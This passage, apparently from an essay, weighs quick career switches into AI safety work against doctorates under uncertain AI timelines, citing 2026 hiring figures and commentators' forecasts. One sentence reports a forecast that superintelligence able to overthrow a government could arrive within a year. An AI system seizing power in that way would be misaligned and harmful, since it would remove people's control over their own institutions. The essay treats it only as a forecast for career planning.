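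These figures undervalue doctorates, because students also do research. If a student's month is worth half that of someone who made the quick switch, the four years add the equivalent of 24 months of work, and the required ratios fall to about 2.8 and 1.3. A good doctorate in a relevant subject could plausibly achieve 1.3, but 2.8 is much harder to reach.

Nobody knows which row is right. In November 2026 Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slowed down, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Suppose the horizon is one, five or ten years, with a one in three chance of each. (Christiano did not give the other two figures.) The average useful time is then

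(9 + 57 + 117) / 3 = 61 months

for the quick switch and 28 months for the doctorate. A month's delay costs only about 1.6 per cent, and the doctorate has to make later work about 2.2 times as valuable. Leaving out the one-year case barely changes this ratio, because that case contributes so few months.

The case for urgency therefore depends on a month being worth more when little time is left. Rodriguez thinks it would be, because what people do in 2027 might decide the future. If each month in the one-year case is worth ten months in the others, a month's delay loses about 4.5 per cent of the value, and the doctorate has to make later work 3.1 times as valuable to be worthwhile.

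A funder can combine rows, paying experienced people to move now while also training juniors who would become supervisors in 2030. Christiano wanted a pause in the development of better AI algorithms, and a one-year pause would increase Zabel's 9 useful months to 21.

Zabel recommends three kinds of work: research that pays off quickly, influencing AI companies from inside or outside, and influencing policy that can move fast. Rodriguez's examples include testing models at METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute, and campaigning for state laws. She also describes someone who had spent about 15 years in operations at an education company. The appeal is for people of many kinds. Yudkowsky wanted people to search for a theory, and little of the work on her list resembles that.

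### Hiring in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 LinkedIn announced that demand for AI safety staff had grown by 91 per cent in a year, while hiring in general was stagnant, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. LinkedIn's definition covers technical research, policy and building safety systems into products. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, includes an analyst at Anthropic who enforces safety rules, including those on child protection, for up to $285,000 a year. The growth may therefore include few jobs of the kind MATS trains people for.

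A percentage without a starting number also does not show how many posts exist or how many stay unfilled. Demand for specialists who install AI systems at other companies grew much faster, by 226 per cent.

Segye Ilbo reports that Anthropic was offering alignment researchers $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and that OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares for research on reducing the most serious risks. If these companies still have trouble filling these jobs, low pay is probably not a reason, though it may be one at non-profits.

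Rodriguez says that many safety organisations can't grow as fast as they need to because they can't find the right people, and that substantial funding is available for good projects. She gives no figures. She discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours and also funds some of the groups she mentions.

### Reasons not to rush

Rodriguez admits that applicants may hear nothing back. Her colleagues who advise career-changers say many drop out when they see how much effort the move takes.

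An appeal to thousands of people could mostly produce more applicants for the same posts. If a post already has 100 good applicants, one more changes who is hired only if that person is better than all of them, and the organisation then gains only the difference between the new hire and the runner-up. An experienced manager who can supervise others is more likely to bring such a gain than a graduate who needs a supervisor.

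The cost of trying depends on when someone leaves their old job. Suppose a person has a 20 per cent chance of finding a safety job that gives them 9 useful months. If they resign first, they give up 12 months of their current work for an expected

0.2 × 9 = 1.8 months

of safety work, so a month of safety work has to be worth about 6.7 times as much as a month of what they did before. If they study and apply in the evenings and resign only after an offer, it only has to be worth more than the work it replaces. Rodriguez's practical advice fits the second plan, since she suggests starting with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading.

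Karnofsky had been more cautious on his blog, Cold Takes. He thought it was bad to rush into a job that was only a moderately good fit, and better, if necessary, to stay out of AI-related work while building skills and waiting for a great fit. He also warned against a heroic attitude and recommended working intensely but sustainably. This is good advice if there are five or ten years left, but if there is only one, people who spend it building skills may never use them.

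Forecasts can also change in less time than it takes to finish a degree. Rodriguez notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but later suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. Many others shortened their forecasts after METR reported on how fast AI research was accelerating. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, agrees that there is a substantial risk of passing a point of no return in 2027, but thinks people have changed their forecasts too much. He advises readers to be prepared for things to look mostly normal in 2029. In a podcast episode that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised, Benjamin Todd considers timelines from a couple of years to a few decades for AI to outperform people at most tasks.

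A doctoral student who expects a short horizon but isn't sure of it could take a year's leave to work on safety, if the university allows it, and return in 2028 if people are still doing the research.
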